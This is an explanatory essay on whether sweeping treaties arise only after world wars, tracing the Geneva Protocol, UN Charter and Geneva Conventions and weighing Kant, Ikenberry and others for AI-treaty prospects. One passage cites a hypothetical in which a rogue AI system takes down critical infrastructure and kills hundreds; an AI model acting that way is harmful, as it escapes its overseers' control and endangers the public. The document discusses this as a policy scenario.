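# World wars and the making of binding international law, with the implications for AI treaties

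## The claim that only world wars produce sweeping treaties

Near the end of each world war, or in the years just after it, governments concluded treaties that limit how states may fight and how they may treat people in their power. Four of them stand out:

- The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 prohibits the use in war of poison gas and bacteriological weapons.
- The Charter of the United Nations, which governments signed in San Francisco on 26 June 1945, created the UN and restricts the use of force between states.
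- The Genocide Convention of 9 December 1948 obliges states to prevent and punish genocide, in peacetime as well as in war.
- The Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949, a set of four, protect wounded and sick soldiers, shipwrecked sailors, prisoners of war and civilians under foreign rule.

Some people conclude from this sequence that governments accept sweeping treaties only after a catastrophe on the scale of a world war, and only when the winners lead. A binding treaty is a written agreement that creates legal obligations for the states that have consented to it. A sweeping treaty is a binding treaty, open to all states, that restricts conduct governments regard as vital to their security or sovereignty. The claim is getting new attention because many people now want a sweeping treaty on artificial intelligence, and would rather have it before a disaster.

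### Who holds the claim now

In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on the global governance of AI, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) writes that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis." As examples, he traces the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, to the First World War and the UN to the Second. He also traces the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo against chemical weapons to the trenches of Ypres and Passchendaele.

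This claim is weaker than "only world wars produce sweeping treaties." Chesterman requires a crisis, which could be much smaller than a world war, and he is writing about institutions more than treaties. He also grants that governments sometimes act fast without a crisis, as they did with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Climate change worries him because action remains difficult even with a crisis and fairly clear science. He expects AI to be harder still, because the technology develops quickly, states do not agree on the problem, and private firms make many of the important decisions. Most international rules on AI so far are not binding.

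Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, draws a similar lesson from poison gas. According to an opinion article in the Kyiv Post, he pointed out that rules on chemical warfare came only after the First World War and feared that governments would act on AI only after a catastrophe involving it.

*The Ukraine War and UN Reform*, a 2022 Crisis Group lecture, makes a more careful version of the claim by sorting shocks by size. Major wars involving the superpowers can bring fundamental change, while lesser crises bring technical and operational change, and some bring none. After the 2003 Iraq war, for instance, UN members created a Human Rights Council and a Peacebuilding Commission, but the United States, China and Russia had no interest in reforming the Security Council and blocked the attempt. The lecturer doubted that the war in Ukraine was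 a "new San Francisco moment," barring a huge escalation.

Some people reject the claim in practice. Global Governance Forum's *Reinventing the United Nations* describes a coalition that wants to convene a conference under Article 109, the UN Charter's review clause, without a war to prompt it. The coalition has not secured the conference, so for now it is evidence of little more than hope.

### How many people the wars killed

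Judging whether an event is "on the scale of a world war" requires a death toll for comparison, and historians disagree about the toll. In *War Losses* (1914-1918-online, 2014), the historian Antoine Prost puts military deaths in the First World War at about 10.06 million, against 9.2 to 9.5 million in the older counts he reviews. For civilian deaths, he reproduces other people's figures and calls them suppositions. No office registered civilian deaths from the war, and nobody can cleanly separate deaths caused by the Allied blockade from those caused by bad administration or the influenza of 1918–19.

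The journalist Mark Piesing (2026), in *Why World War II Was History's Deadliest War*, gives the usual totals of roughly 20 million dead in the First World War and 60 to 80 million in the Second, or around 3 percent of the people then alive. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda (2024), in *The Hidden Victims*, thinks the standard civilian figures are much too low. He estimates that some 65 million of the two wars' roughly 100 million dead were civilians, compared with a common estimate of 35 million. Famine alone may have killed 30 million. Fintan Lane, in a review of *The Hidden Victims*, gives the conservative estimates that Ó Gráda disputes: 9.7 million civilians and 9 million combatants in the First World War, and 25.5 million civilians and 15 million combatants in the Second. Estimates also depend heavily on when the count stops. Ó Gráda's 20 to 21 million famine deaths for the Second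 World War include deaths up to 1947, because people continue to die of hunger and disease after an armistice.

This disagreement makes little difference to the argument about treaties, though, because even the conservative count for the smaller war is nearly 19 million deaths. A war-scale catastrophe, meaning an event whose deaths and disruption are comparable to those of a world war, therefore starts at around 20 million deaths.

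### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A government usually signs a treaty first, which signals support for the text but seldom creates the full obligation. Ratification is the formal act by which a signatory agrees to be bound, often after a vote in the national legislature. A state that did not sign can join later by accession, which has the same effect as ratification. The treaty binds its parties once it enters into force, and each treaty has its own rule for when that happens.

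These steps can be decades apart, as the dates in the U.S. Department of State's *Geneva Protocol* show. The Protocol binds each state from the day it deposits its ratification with the French government, and only toward other states that have done the same. France ratified in 1926. The United States signed in 1925 and a Senate committee backed the treaty in 1926, but opponents lobbied hard, and the full Senate did not vote until December 1974. The Protocol has bound the United States since 10 April 1975, almost fifty years after it signed.

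The Genocide Convention could enter into force only ninety days after the twentieth ratification or accession. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the prevention and punishment of the crime of genocide*, Australia signed on 11 December 1948 and ratified on 8 July 1949, but was not bound until 12 January 1951, when the convention entered into force for its first parties. States are still joining; the database lists Djibouti's accession on 25 February 2026, with effect from 26 May.

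States can also join a treaty with reservations, which are statements that exclude or change some of the treaty's effects for the state making them. Britain, France and the Soviet Union each declared that the Geneva Protocol would cease to bind them if an enemy, or an enemy's ally, broke it. This made the ban on using gas closer to a promise not to use it first. Several governments later dropped such reservations, including Ireland in 1972 and France in 1996. States also made reservations to the Genocide Convention early on, and these took up nine pages of the volume in which the United Nations (1951) published the treaty.

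Finally, a state can be bound by a rule it never signed. Customary international law consists of practices that states generally follow because they believe the law requires them to. Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Geneva Conventions 1949 and Additional Protocols I and II 1977* describes humanitarian law, the body of rules on conduct in war, as having become customary, so that it binds even states outside the conventions. President Franklin Roosevelt gave an early hint of this idea in June 1943, when the United States had not ratified the Geneva Protocol. He declared that "the general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed gas, and promised that his country would not use it unless its enemies did so first. Lawyers use statements like this as evidence that governments treat a rule as law. Custom matters less for the 1949 Geneva Conventions, at least between states, because every state has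 ratified them, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) dates to 2013.

### Timing, scale and leadership

The general claim combines three ideas, about timing, scale and leadership, and any of them could be true while the others are false. The first is that bursts of lawmaking (a few years in which states conclude several sweeping treaties) follow world wars. The second is that only a catastrophe on at least the scale of such a war can produce these treaties. The third is that sweeping treaties need a victor-led order, meaning rules and institutions designed mainly by the states that won a major war and backed by their power.

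People who argue about this claim often confuse necessary conditions with sufficient ones. The First World War was a necessary condition for the Geneva Protocol if there would have been no such ban without the war, and a sufficient condition if the war guaranteed the ban.

The U.S. Department of State history counts against both readings. States had prohibited poison gas before 1914, and the victors presented their 1919 ban as a reaffirmation, so some prohibition was possible without the war. In 1922 a conference in Washington produced another ban, which the U.S. Senate approved without a dissenting vote. It never entered into force, because France objected to clauses on submarines in the same treaty, so the war had not yet been enough to secure this ban, even with largely the same victors negotiating. The war may still have been necessary for a particular kind of ban, such as one that covered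 bacteriological weapons or one that most great powers would ratify.

The claim that only world wars produce sweeping treaties means that a world war is necessary for such a treaty. A sweeping treaty made without a world war would disprove the claim, but a world war that produced no treaty would not.

The timing part of the claim would fail if governments concluded sweeping treaties about as often in quiet decades as in the years after world wars. The length of the window counted as "after" can determine the result. Fifteen-year windows following 1918 and 1945 cover thirty of the forty-two years up to 1960, so most treaties of the period would fall inside them by chance. Chesterman's own IAEA example dates from 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima. It is also unclear when the window should start. The San Francisco conference that founded the United Nations opened on 25 April 1945, while Germany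 and Japan were still fighting, and Joe Cirincione (2026), in *What Is the United Nations Good For?*, traces the idea for the organization to a meeting between Roosevelt and Churchill in August 1941, before the United States had entered the war.

A single sweeping treaty made without a catastrophe on the scale of a world war would refute the part of the claim about scale. The Montreal Protocol is the obvious candidate, though defenders of the claim can reply that refrigerants and spray-can propellants were never vital to anyone's security. That reply is fair if the definition of "sweeping" is fixed beforehand. If they tighten the definition each time someone cites a peacetime treaty, no evidence could count against the claim.

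Writers on AI already disagree about how large a disaster it would take to produce a sweeping treaty. They use the term "warning shot" for a harmful or alarming event, short of global catastrophe, that makes a larger future danger credible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sketches a future in which a rogue AI system takes down critical infrastructure and causes hundreds of deaths, after which countries agree to measures such as restricting the size of new AI training runs. Hundreds of deaths is about one hundred-thousandth of the toll of a world war. The paper presents this scenario as plausible, not as a forecast.

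*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model of a race between AI developers to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Each developer weighs the payoff from leading against the payoff from following. A disaster reduces both payoffs by the same amount, so the loss cancels out when the two are set equal. Learning that a disaster would be worse than expected therefore does little to slow the race. The exception is an event severe enough to make governments change the payoffs themselves, for example by imposing liability on developers. The model does not specify how severe the event would have to be, and it need not kill anywhere near 20 million people.

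The usual evidence for the part of the claim about leadership is the UN. *UN reform* (Mail & Guardian, 2026), which argues for change, says the Charter was designed to serve the interests of the victorious nations. A sweeping treaty would count against this part of the claim if its central terms came from states that were not victors, or if it took hold while a leading victor stayed out. The Geneva Protocol is an awkward case because the United States started the discussion in 1925 but then stayed out for half a century, and Poland, which was not a great power, proposed adding bacteriological weapons.

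The claim concerns the making of treaties, so a treaty counts even if states later broke it. The Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia's *international law* (2024) says that attempts to prohibit weapons after the First World War failed, as the Second World War showed. The State Department history considers only gas and finds that states generally observed the Protocol in that war, although Italy had earlier used gas in Ethiopia.

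### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theories of international order can explain why the winner of a war would choose to bind itself, but a plausible explanation may describe something that never happened. Negotiating records are better evidence of what did happen, because they show who proposed a clause, who resisted it and whether a draft existed before the war. The 1949 Geneva conference revised older provisions as well as writing new ones, according to the ICRC's *The Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, so the Second World War does not explain the whole text. Delegates also have reasons to exaggerate the war's influence in their speeches, whatever their governments' actual motives.

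Counts of treaties and intergovernmental organizations over two centuries can show when agreements were made relative to other wars as well as the two world wars. An intergovernmental organization is a standing body created by agreement among at least three states, with a secretariat and regular meetings. A simple count, however, gives a postal agreement the same weight as the UN Charter.

A failed treaty can show that a world war is not enough to produce a sweeping agreement. Governments could not agree on international control of atomic energy after 1945, even though a world war had just ended, the victors were powerful and the weapon was new and frightening. Peacetime treaties are the strongest evidence against the claim that only world wars produce sweeping treaties, because they can show that a war is not necessary. They still need to be read carefully, since a treaty concluded in a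 quiet year may rest on institutions that an earlier war left behind.

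## Theories of why victors write binding rules

### Kant on war and exhaustion

The idea that war pushes states into binding agreements is much older than the world wars. Kant's *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) begins with individuals. People want company, but each also wants everything to go his own way, and the harm they do one another eventually forces them to live under common laws. Kant thought states were in the same position. War, the cost of arming for it, and the resulting hardship even in peacetime lead them to make "inadequate and tentative attempts" at order. Only "after devastations, revolutions, and even complete exhaustion" do they join a league of nations, in which even the smallest state can rely on the united power of all for its security. Kant adds that states could have used reason to reach this conclusion at the start.

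Kant's argument gives little support to the claim that sweeping treaties need a victor-led order, because it gives victors no role. He expects shared suffering to move states toward binding law, and it would presumably affect winners and losers alike. He also doesn't single out the largest wars, since he counts a long and expensive arms race too. The argument is very hard to test, because Kant expected the process to take so long that the history known to him revealed "something, but very little" of its course, and he allowed for many failed attempts.

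Kant also does not explain why a government that has just won a major war would accept limits. It may be exhausted, but it is also stronger than the states around it.

### Ikenberry's bargain

In *After Victory* (2000), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry tries to explain why victors write binding rules. A major war destroys the old rules and leaves some states far stronger than the rest. The winner gains what he calls a "windfall" of power. It can dominate the other states, withdraw and leave them to their disputes, or use its position to build a lasting order that the others will accept.

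Building an order appeals most to a winner that expects its lead to shrink. In *Institutionalized Disagreement*, a 2002 exchange of letters by Jervis, Nau and Schweller, Henry Nau quotes the book's key line: "the leading state enters the postwar period sitting on a declining power base." Such a state gives up some of what it could extract in the first years, and accepts some limits on how it uses its power, in exchange for rules and organizations that will still favor it when it is weaker. It also has less need to threaten states that regard the arrangement as legitimate.

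Ikenberry asks why weaker states would consent to such rules. By tying themselves to a much stronger state, they risk domination, and if they expect it to decline, they might get better terms by waiting. He answers that they fear the winner will dominate or abandon them in the meantime. Rules that commit the winner to consult its partners and to stay address both fears. The wider the gap in power, the more the weaker states have to fear and the more the winner has to offer.

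Ikenberry calls an order "constitutional" to the extent that its institutions "limit the returns to power." He compares this to domestic politics, where the party that loses an election can accept the result because the winner cannot use one victory to rule forever. He does not present the winner as generous. After 1945, he writes, the United States tried to lock other states in while leaving itself as free as possible, and it accepted limits on its own conduct in return.

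A promise of restraint is worth little if nobody believes it, and democracies are easier to believe because they make decisions more openly. Foreign governments can see those decisions coming and lobby against them. Ikenberry also thinks that institutions linking democracies are harder to abandon than those linking other kinds of states.

### Four settlements compared

Ikenberry tests the argument on the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 and on the end of the Cold War. In 1815 Britain was the leading power, but most of the governments it dealt with were not democratic and could not make reliable commitments. His example is Tsar Alexander of Russia, whose foreign policy was highly personal and eccentric. A proposed general guarantee of security failed, although the great powers began to manage their relations through regular conferences.

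By 1919, more of the leading powers were democracies, and European governments wanted an American security commitment. Ikenberry thinks a bargain was achievable when Woodrow Wilson proposed the League of Nations. He blames the failure largely on Wilson's stubbornness, clumsy use of American power and missed opportunities. He may be right, but his theory becomes hard to refute if he can attribute its main failure to personality and bad luck.

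The 1945 settlement fits this theory best. The United States was far more dominant than it had been in 1919, or than Britain had been in 1815, and European governments were especially eager for commitments. Between 1944 and 1951, the United States led the creation of the Bretton Woods institutions for money and lending, the UN, NATO and a security treaty with Japan.

The end of the Cold War is a different case because the United States gained a new windfall of power without fighting a great war. Ikenberry uses it mainly to test whether the institutions of the 1940s had any effect of their own. If only fear of the Soviet Union had held them together, they should have weakened when it collapsed, but they did not. He also thinks they helped end the conflict peacefully. Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because they thought Western institutions made the West less likely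 to exploit Soviet weakness.

Ikenberry has one case that fits well, but two other settlements on his list count against any simple link between war and law. After the great wars that ended in 1648 and 1713, the winners mostly separated and balanced the power of the major states rather than binding them through joint institutions. By his own account, then, a major war is not enough to produce an order of binding institutions.

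The theory may also explain only some of the postwar rules. The historian Alex Roland, reviewing the book, notes that Ikenberry sees two American orders after 1945, one to contain the communist bloc and another, rich in institutions, among the Western democracies and Japan. The theory works best for the Western order, which had limited membership. A sweeping treaty is open to all states, including the rivals that the containment order was built to hold back. The theory's success in explaining NATO therefore does not show that the same bargain produced the Genocide Convention or the Geneva Conventions.

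### A two-period example

The following example, which is not Ikenberry's, uses invented numbers to show how the trade could benefit both sides. Suppose the victor is strong in the first of two periods and weaker in the second. In each period, the two sides have 100 units to share with rules but only 80 without them, because conflict wastes resources.

| | Victor, period 1 | Victor, period 2 | Victor, total | Others, period 1 | Others, period 2 | Others, total |
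|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without rules | 70 | 35 | 105 | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| With rules | 60 | 55 | 115 | 40 | 45 | 85 |

Both sides end up better off. The victor gives up 10 units in the first period to gain 20 in the second. The others gain 30 in the first period, when they are most exposed, and nothing in the second.

This depends heavily on the victor expecting to decline. If it expects to keep 70 in both periods without rules, it gets 140 and refuses the 115. An AI leader that expected to pull further ahead might refuse for the same reason. If the victor is unsure and puts the chance of decline at *p*, it expects 140 − 35*p* without rules and would get 115 with them whether or not it declines. It therefore prefers the rules only if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Even a victor certain of its decline refuses if it is impatient enough to value the second period less than half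 as much as the first.

A victor that refuses this deal might still accept a different one. If it stays strong, the others get only 10 units per period without rules, and the two sides share 160 in total. Rules would raise that total to 200. A split of 150 for the victor and 50 for the others would still leave everyone better off than conflict, so a confident victor may hold out for rules that favor it more heavily.

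The leading state must also strike the bargain before it declines. *Summer Reading*, a Council on Foreign Relations note on Ikenberry's later book *Liberal Leviathan*, summarizes his view that a bargain is most likely when the leading state is highly dominant, can credibly promise restraint, and faces others willing to be locked in. According to the note, the United States is already in relative decline and is unlikely to be able to strike another. The best time for a bargain would be when a state knows it is at its peak, and the end of a war may be one of the few times that happens.

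Finally, these figures hold only if both sides keep their word. In the first period, the victor could promise to take 60 and then take 70. In the second period, the others receive 45 whether or not the rules survive, so these figures give them no reason to defend the rules.

### Whether rules can bind the strong

Randall Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's book but doubts that institutions effectively limit a dominant state. As a realist, he explains international politics mainly by the power and interests of states. He argues that an institution controlled by a strong state can bind weaker states but not the state that controls it, while an institution independent of the strong state has no means of binding it. Schweller thinks America's allies stayed loyal after the Cold War because they trusted American intentions, regardless of the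 rules.

Marc Trachtenberg (2025), in *The Rules-Based International Order*, supports much of this with archival evidence. He finds that NATO did little to restrict American freedom of action. The United States set up its own military command in Europe so that it could act outside NATO's command structure, and during the Berlin crisis of 1958–62 it was prepared to act without Britain and France if they held back. The allies did sometimes get their way, as when France refused in 1954 to ratify the European Defense Community treaty, which Washington badly wanted. But Trachtenberg attributes this to their political weight, because the United States needed their cooperation against the Soviet Union.

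Trachtenberg accepts half of Ikenberry's argument about NATO. The alliance made the United States less likely to withdraw from Europe, which eased the fear of abandonment even if it did little about the fear of domination. He objects more broadly to Ikenberry's account of 1945, because Roosevelt's wartime plan was for four great powers to police a world in which everyone else had disarmed, which is closer to domination than to a constitutional bargain. He also notes that Ikenberry's later books put less emphasis on the postwar moment and describe order-building as a "rolling" process. If that is right, the few years after a victory matter less than *After Victory* suggests.

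Robert Jervis gives the best reply to Schweller in his letter in *Institutionalized Disagreement*. He concedes that an institution will not stop a major power whose leaders have decided to break the rules, but he thinks it can matter much earlier, by changing habits, building up supporters inside governments, and affecting which tools leaders have when a crisis comes. In one of his examples, the armed forces of Britain, Germany and the United States disliked chemical weapons and neglected them between the wars, so gas was a less attractive option when leaders considered it in the Second World War. This shows how a restraint could work without anyone obeying it at the decisive moment. However, the example does not show that the Geneva Protocol caused the neglect, and it comes from military organizations inside states, where Jervis expects institutions to be stronger.

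Schweller answers that this kind of influence is very difficult to disprove, since Jervis could always say there would have been more violations without the institution. He suggests checking whether other states depart from the leading state's rules more often as that state declines. If they do, the rules depended on its power all along. If they depart less often, Jervis is probably right about habit and learning.

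This dispute is mostly about what happens after governments have written the rules, since a treaty can exist without restraining anyone. But it also affects how we explain why governments write them. Weaker states accept Ikenberry's bargain because they believe the rules will restrain the winner. If Schweller is right and the weaker states know it, they must be signing for another reason, such as pressure, money or protection against another state.

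### Rules aimed at a rival

Kyle Lascurettes agrees that dominant states write the rules but thinks they do it mainly to weaken rivals. In his 2020 book *Orders of Exclusion*, he argues that they seek fundamental changes to international order only when they see a major new threat to their security or primacy, and that they design the new rules against whoever poses it. A military threat leads to rules about behavior, such as a ban on conquest. An ideological threat also leads to rules about membership, which keep out states with the wrong kind of government. *Roundtable XII-12* (Shifrinson, Ashford and colleagues, 2021) collects four reviews of the book and Lascurettes's response. One reviewer, Seva Gunitsky, says that on this view order-building looks more like constructing a cage than putting up a lighthouse for everyone.

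Lascurettes also examines occasions when a leading state could have rewritten the rules and chose not to, including 1848, 1856 and 1989. He attributes each to a low or falling sense of threat. Studying these cases is better than studying only the famous settlements, but Gunitsky sees a danger of circularity. Perceptions of threat are vague, so a researcher can take new rules as a sign that leaders felt threatened and an absence of new rules as a sign that they did not. To avoid this, a researcher would have to establish from documents what leaders feared before looking at the rules they wrote.

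The League of Nations is the most disputed case. Lascurettes argues that Wilson designed much of it in response to the Bolshevik Revolution. Gunitsky objects that Britain and France were probably more worried about Germany, and that the United States ended up excluding itself. Lascurettes replies that Wilson and his Republican opponents disagreed about which threat was most serious, and that this explains why the Senate kept the country out. This reply makes the theory compatible with the United States either joining or staying out.

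Ikenberry, another reviewer, thinks the two theories overlap, because a state that binds its friends together usually also shuts somebody out. He sees the two as inseparable in the American order after 1945. He also thinks Lascurettes underrates the lessons leaders draw from the past. In his view, Roosevelt's overriding aim was to prevent another Great Depression and another collapse of democracy, not to exclude the Soviet Union. Lascurettes accepts that every order mixes inclusion and exclusion, and that learning from the past sometimes explains a case as well as his own theory does, or better. They still disagree about whether a dominant state thinks mostly about its relations with its partners, as Ikenberry expects, or about its enemies, as Lascurettes does.

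His theory needs some adjustment to explain a sweeping treaty, because the enemy can also join. The treaty's terms would have to exclude the enemy. For example, a victor might ban a weapon its rival depends on, or protect rights that the rival's government could not survive granting.

Neither theory can establish that a war is necessary for sweeping treaties, because of how the cases were selected. Lascurettes chose cases that followed either a major war or the collapse of a great power, and Ikenberry's cases have a similar bias. Comparing such cases can show why one settlement was more ambitious than another, but not whether governments make sweeping treaties at other times. Timothy Sayle, the historian among the reviewers, asks what was happening between 1856 and 1914, a period Lascurettes's criteria excluded but which he agrees deserves study.

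### Policy windows

Manangan, in another review of Lascurettes's book, describes its opportunities for change as "unique windows of time." The political scientist John Kingdon had already developed the idea of a policy window in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how health and transport issues rose and fell in Washington. Kingdon asked why an idea that officials had ignored for years could suddenly become policy. He found that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely independently. Specialists work on their favorite solutions whether or not anyone is asking for them, while elections and other events change the politics separately. A window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives people a chance to join the three, and it may close quickly.

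On this view, a shock matters only if a workable solution and enough political support are available while people are still paying attention. A terrible war could produce no treaty on a subject because nobody had a usable text, or because one indispensable government refused, as France did with the treaty containing the 1922 gas ban. A shock much smaller than a world war could also be enough if the draft and the coalition were already in place.

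The idea of a policy window fits diplomacy less well than it fits Washington, because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, while Congress can pass a law over a minority's objections. The idea also invites hindsight, since it is easy to say after a failure that the window was never open. It is most useful when someone can identify the proposals and their supporters before the outcome is known.

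### What the archives and counts should show

All of these theories are consistent with a burst of lawmaking after 1945, so finding such a burst would do little to help us choose between them. They differ more in the details.

If Kant is right, the records should show governments on every side citing the costs of war, and small and defeated states should be as eager for binding rules as the victors. More destructive wars should lead to more agreements, whoever wins, and a more burdensome arms race should sometimes do so too.

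If Ikenberry is right, the victor's own papers should show officials describing their advantage as temporary and discussing accepting limits in return for lasting rules, while weaker governments ask for commitments that it will not abandon or dominate them. Institution-building should increase most after wars that leave one state far ahead, especially if that state and its main partners are democracies. There should be more of it after 1945 than after 1919, and more after 1919 than after 1815. A large rise in the 1990s would suggest that a shift in power can have this effect without a war's death toll.

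Schweller might expect a similar pattern in the number of agreements, so counting them will not settle his disagreement with Ikenberry. Drafts of the agreements could help if they show the leading state removing clauses that would restrict it or reserving a right to ignore them. A record of compliance over several decades, including the years when the leading state was losing power, would also help.

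The most important evidence for Lascurettes's theory is documents in which officials identify a new threat. If he is right, these documents should predate the proposed rules, and the rules should change when the threat does. He would expect few fundamental changes after a war that left the leading state feeling safe, even if many people had died, and little change after 1989.

If Kingdon's approach is right, the treaties that succeeded after a war should often be based on drafts that lawyers, officials or campaigners had prepared before it. Where no draft existed, governments should have concluded treaties late or not at all, even when the war had made the problem obvious. The number of deaths should then be a poor predictor of which treaties they concluded.

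## Poison gas and the 1925 Geneva Protocol

### The 1899 ban and the cylinders at Ypres

Governments first banned gas warfare in 1899, during peacetime and sixteen years before any army used gas on a large scale. At the Hague Peace Conference that year, delegates from twenty-six states considered a declaration against projectiles "the object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases." Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval delegate, objected that nobody had tested such shells and that they might prove decisive without causing needless suffering. The United States refused to sign, and Britain then declined too because the declaration lacked consensus.

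Jean Pascal Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, reconstructs what followed, largely from the League of Nations archives. He notes that the same delegates banned "poison or poisoned weapons" without discussion but debated gas at length. He thinks they saw poison as natural and primitive, and gas as a product of modern chemistry. The two bans then developed separately, which made it harder to argue later that the old rule against poison already covered gas.

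In April 1915, outside the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. This arguably complied with the letter of the 1899 Hague declaration, which banned only projectiles designed to spread gas. The loophole soon stopped mattering, because armies on both sides went on to fire gas shells, which the declaration plainly covered.

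By 1918 gas was routine. Senior commanders had left decisions about gas shells to officers in the field, and soldiers put up with gas much as they did with rain, rats and sniping. When the ICRC appealed against it that February, both sides questioned the organization's motives. Britain officially counted 180,983 gas casualties among its soldiers, of whom 6,062, or 3.3 percent, died. These figures are too low because they left out whole categories of casualties, as papers declassified later show, and because nobody yet had data on long-term effects. Even so, Zanders finds that other weapons caused far higher casualty rates.

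### Article 171 and the near-legalization of gas

The victors' first postwar ban on poison gas applied only to Germany. Article 171 of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles describes the use of gas as "being prohibited," as if a general rule already existed, and then forbids Germany to make or import it. The Allies kept their own gas programs. Britain also wanted Germany to reveal its chemical manufacturing processes, but President Wilson suspected a commercial motive and resisted. The final treaty imposed a weaker duty of disclosure. General revulsion against gas fits these events less well than Lascurettes's theory that dominant states aim new rules at a rival.

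Governments kept using poison gas after the First World War. *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015), an essay on Zanders's website The Trench, reports that British forces used gas against the Bolsheviks in 1919 and that Spain used it against Berber rebels in Morocco between 1921 and 1927. French aircraft dropped mustard gas near Fez in the same colonial war.

The League began discussing poison gas in 1920, at Britain's request. Its military advisers replied that gas was cruel, but no more so than some other weapons, as long as armies used it only against combatants. The great powers were content to drop the matter, but smaller states kept raising it in the League's Assembly, where every member had one vote.

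At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the great powers came close to making gas a lawful weapon. A subcommittee of experts from the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan met without keeping minutes. On 6 January 1922 it proposed banning gas attacks on cities and other large groups of civilians but allowing armies to use gas against each other. Its members argued that nobody could police research, that several war gases had major civilian uses, and that no country could risk being unprepared for an enemy that broke a ban. The American, British and French experts, who knew most about gas, insisted most strongly that it was a weapon like any other.

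The American delegation overruled its own experts. Its advisory committee, which President Harding had chosen to represent prominent national organizations, called gas "abhorrent to civilization." According to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the Navy's General Board also wanted a complete ban. Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, drafted a prohibition using the language of Article 171, and the five powers adopted it as Article 5 of their treaty on submarines and gas.

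The U.S. Senate approved the treaty by 72 votes to 0, but it never took effect because France objected to the submarine clauses. As a result, the United States never sent other states the invitation it had promised. Five Central American governments included the substance of Article 5 in a regional treaty, which entered into force in November 1924.

### How a conference on the arms trade banned gas

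The conference that produced the Protocol was called to control the arms trade, not gas. In 1919 the Allies had drawn up an arms trade treaty because they worried that surplus weapons from the war would reach rebels in the colonies and in eastern Europe. It failed, mainly because the United States would not ratify it. The League organized a second attempt in Geneva, which forty-four delegations attended from 4 May to 17 June 1925, and took care to leave out anything the United States might object to.

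On 7 May Theodore Burton, the congressman leading the American delegation, proposed a ban on exporting gas intended for war. General Kazimierz Sosnkowski of Poland immediately asked the conference to include bacteriological weapons.

The export ban soon ran into two problems. The first was that chemicals used in gas warfare also had ordinary uses in industry, medicine and farming, which arms-control specialists now call "dual use." A chemist from Columbia University had advised that factories could switch to making war gases "almost overnight." The second was that the ban would have been unfair, because countries with large chemical industries could keep making gas for themselves while countries without them could no longer buy any. Several small states pointed out that they would then have to build their own gas factories, which would work against disarmament. General de Marinis of Italy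 concluded that a universal promise not to use gas mattered far more than a ban on selling it.

This raised the question of whether using gas was already illegal, and the conference's legal committee could not agree. The Washington treaty was not in force, and many delegates doubted that the Versailles clause created a general rule. Most delegates also lacked instructions to negotiate a ban on use. At the end of May the military committee therefore recommended leaving the ban to a special conference, which Britain and Italy had proposed and Poland had supported.

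The conference changed course on 5 June. Colonel Lohner of Switzerland argued that the delegates could recognize a prohibition on gas immediately instead of hoping for one later. Burton then proposed turning Article 5 into a separate agreement that any state could sign. He added that President Coolidge would call his own conference if this one failed to act. Hawera Star's *Arms Conference* (1925) reported the threat in New Zealand three days later. Almost every delegation that spoke supported the Swiss and American proposals.

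Just before this, Washington had a more modest aim. In a telegram of 3 June, the U.S. Department of State's *500.A14/286*, the secretary of state suggested that Burton propose a resolution expressing the hope that each country would try to stop its own exports, as a way of "retaining initiative." So the American government arrived at a general ban partly because its original idea had failed and it did not want to lose control of the subject.

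The decisive proposals for the ban on use came from Switzerland and the United States. The U.S. Department of State's history attributes the ban to a French suggestion, but the minutes that Zanders cites do not support this. A French delegate helped explain why the export ban would not work, though on 5 June France mainly repeated its usual demand for collective security.

The draft of the new agreement left out bacteriological weapons, and on 8 June Sosnkowski protested. He said that germs were cheaper and easier to produce than gas, could be made in complete secrecy, and would spread beyond anyone's control. Burton had no instructions on the subject but accepted the addition immediately, and nobody objected.

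Zanders explains Poland's persistence by its recent history and its location. Typhus, cholera and influenza had killed hundreds of thousands there, and the country shared a long border with Soviet Russia, which had declined to attend the conference. The press also carried rumors of a Soviet germ-weapons program. In 2020 the historian Andrzej Krajewski wrote that Polish intelligence on Soviet experiments had persuaded the Americans to support Poland. Zanders thinks such an exchange would explain a good deal, but the content of the intelligence is still unknown.

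### What the Protocol bans and who joined it

The Protocol is about a page long. Its preamble, as reproduced in NTI's *1925 Geneva Protocol Text* (1925), declares that treaties binding most of the world's powers had already prohibited gas. This overstated the law, which the conference's own lawyers had been unable to settle, but it allowed governments to "accept this prohibition" as an existing rule instead of debating a new one. They then extended it to "bacteriological methods of warfare" and agreed "to be bound as between themselves."

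States could still develop, make and store gas and germ weapons. The Protocol has no inspections or penalties, and it created no body to investigate an alleged attack. It binds its parties only "as between themselves", which leaves out states that have not joined, colonial subjects and rebels. Zanders reads the text as a contract, under which a party that suffers a gas attack may reply with gas. The British, French and Soviet reservations stated this right explicitly, so for these states the Protocol amounted to a promise not to use these weapons first. Some governments took decades to give up the right to reply in kind. Canada renounced it for germ weapons in 1991 and for gas only in 1999.

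Delegates signed the Protocol on 17 June 1925, and it entered into force on 8 February 1928. The dates on which some important states joined, according to the U.S. Department of State, are as follows:

| State | Date of joining |
|---|---|
| France | 10 May 1926 |
| Italy | 3 April 1928 |
| Soviet Union | 5 April 1928 |
| Germany | 25 April 1929 |
| Britain | 9 April 1930 |
| Ethiopia | 7 October 1935 |
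| Japan | 21 May 1970 |
| United States | 10 April 1975 |

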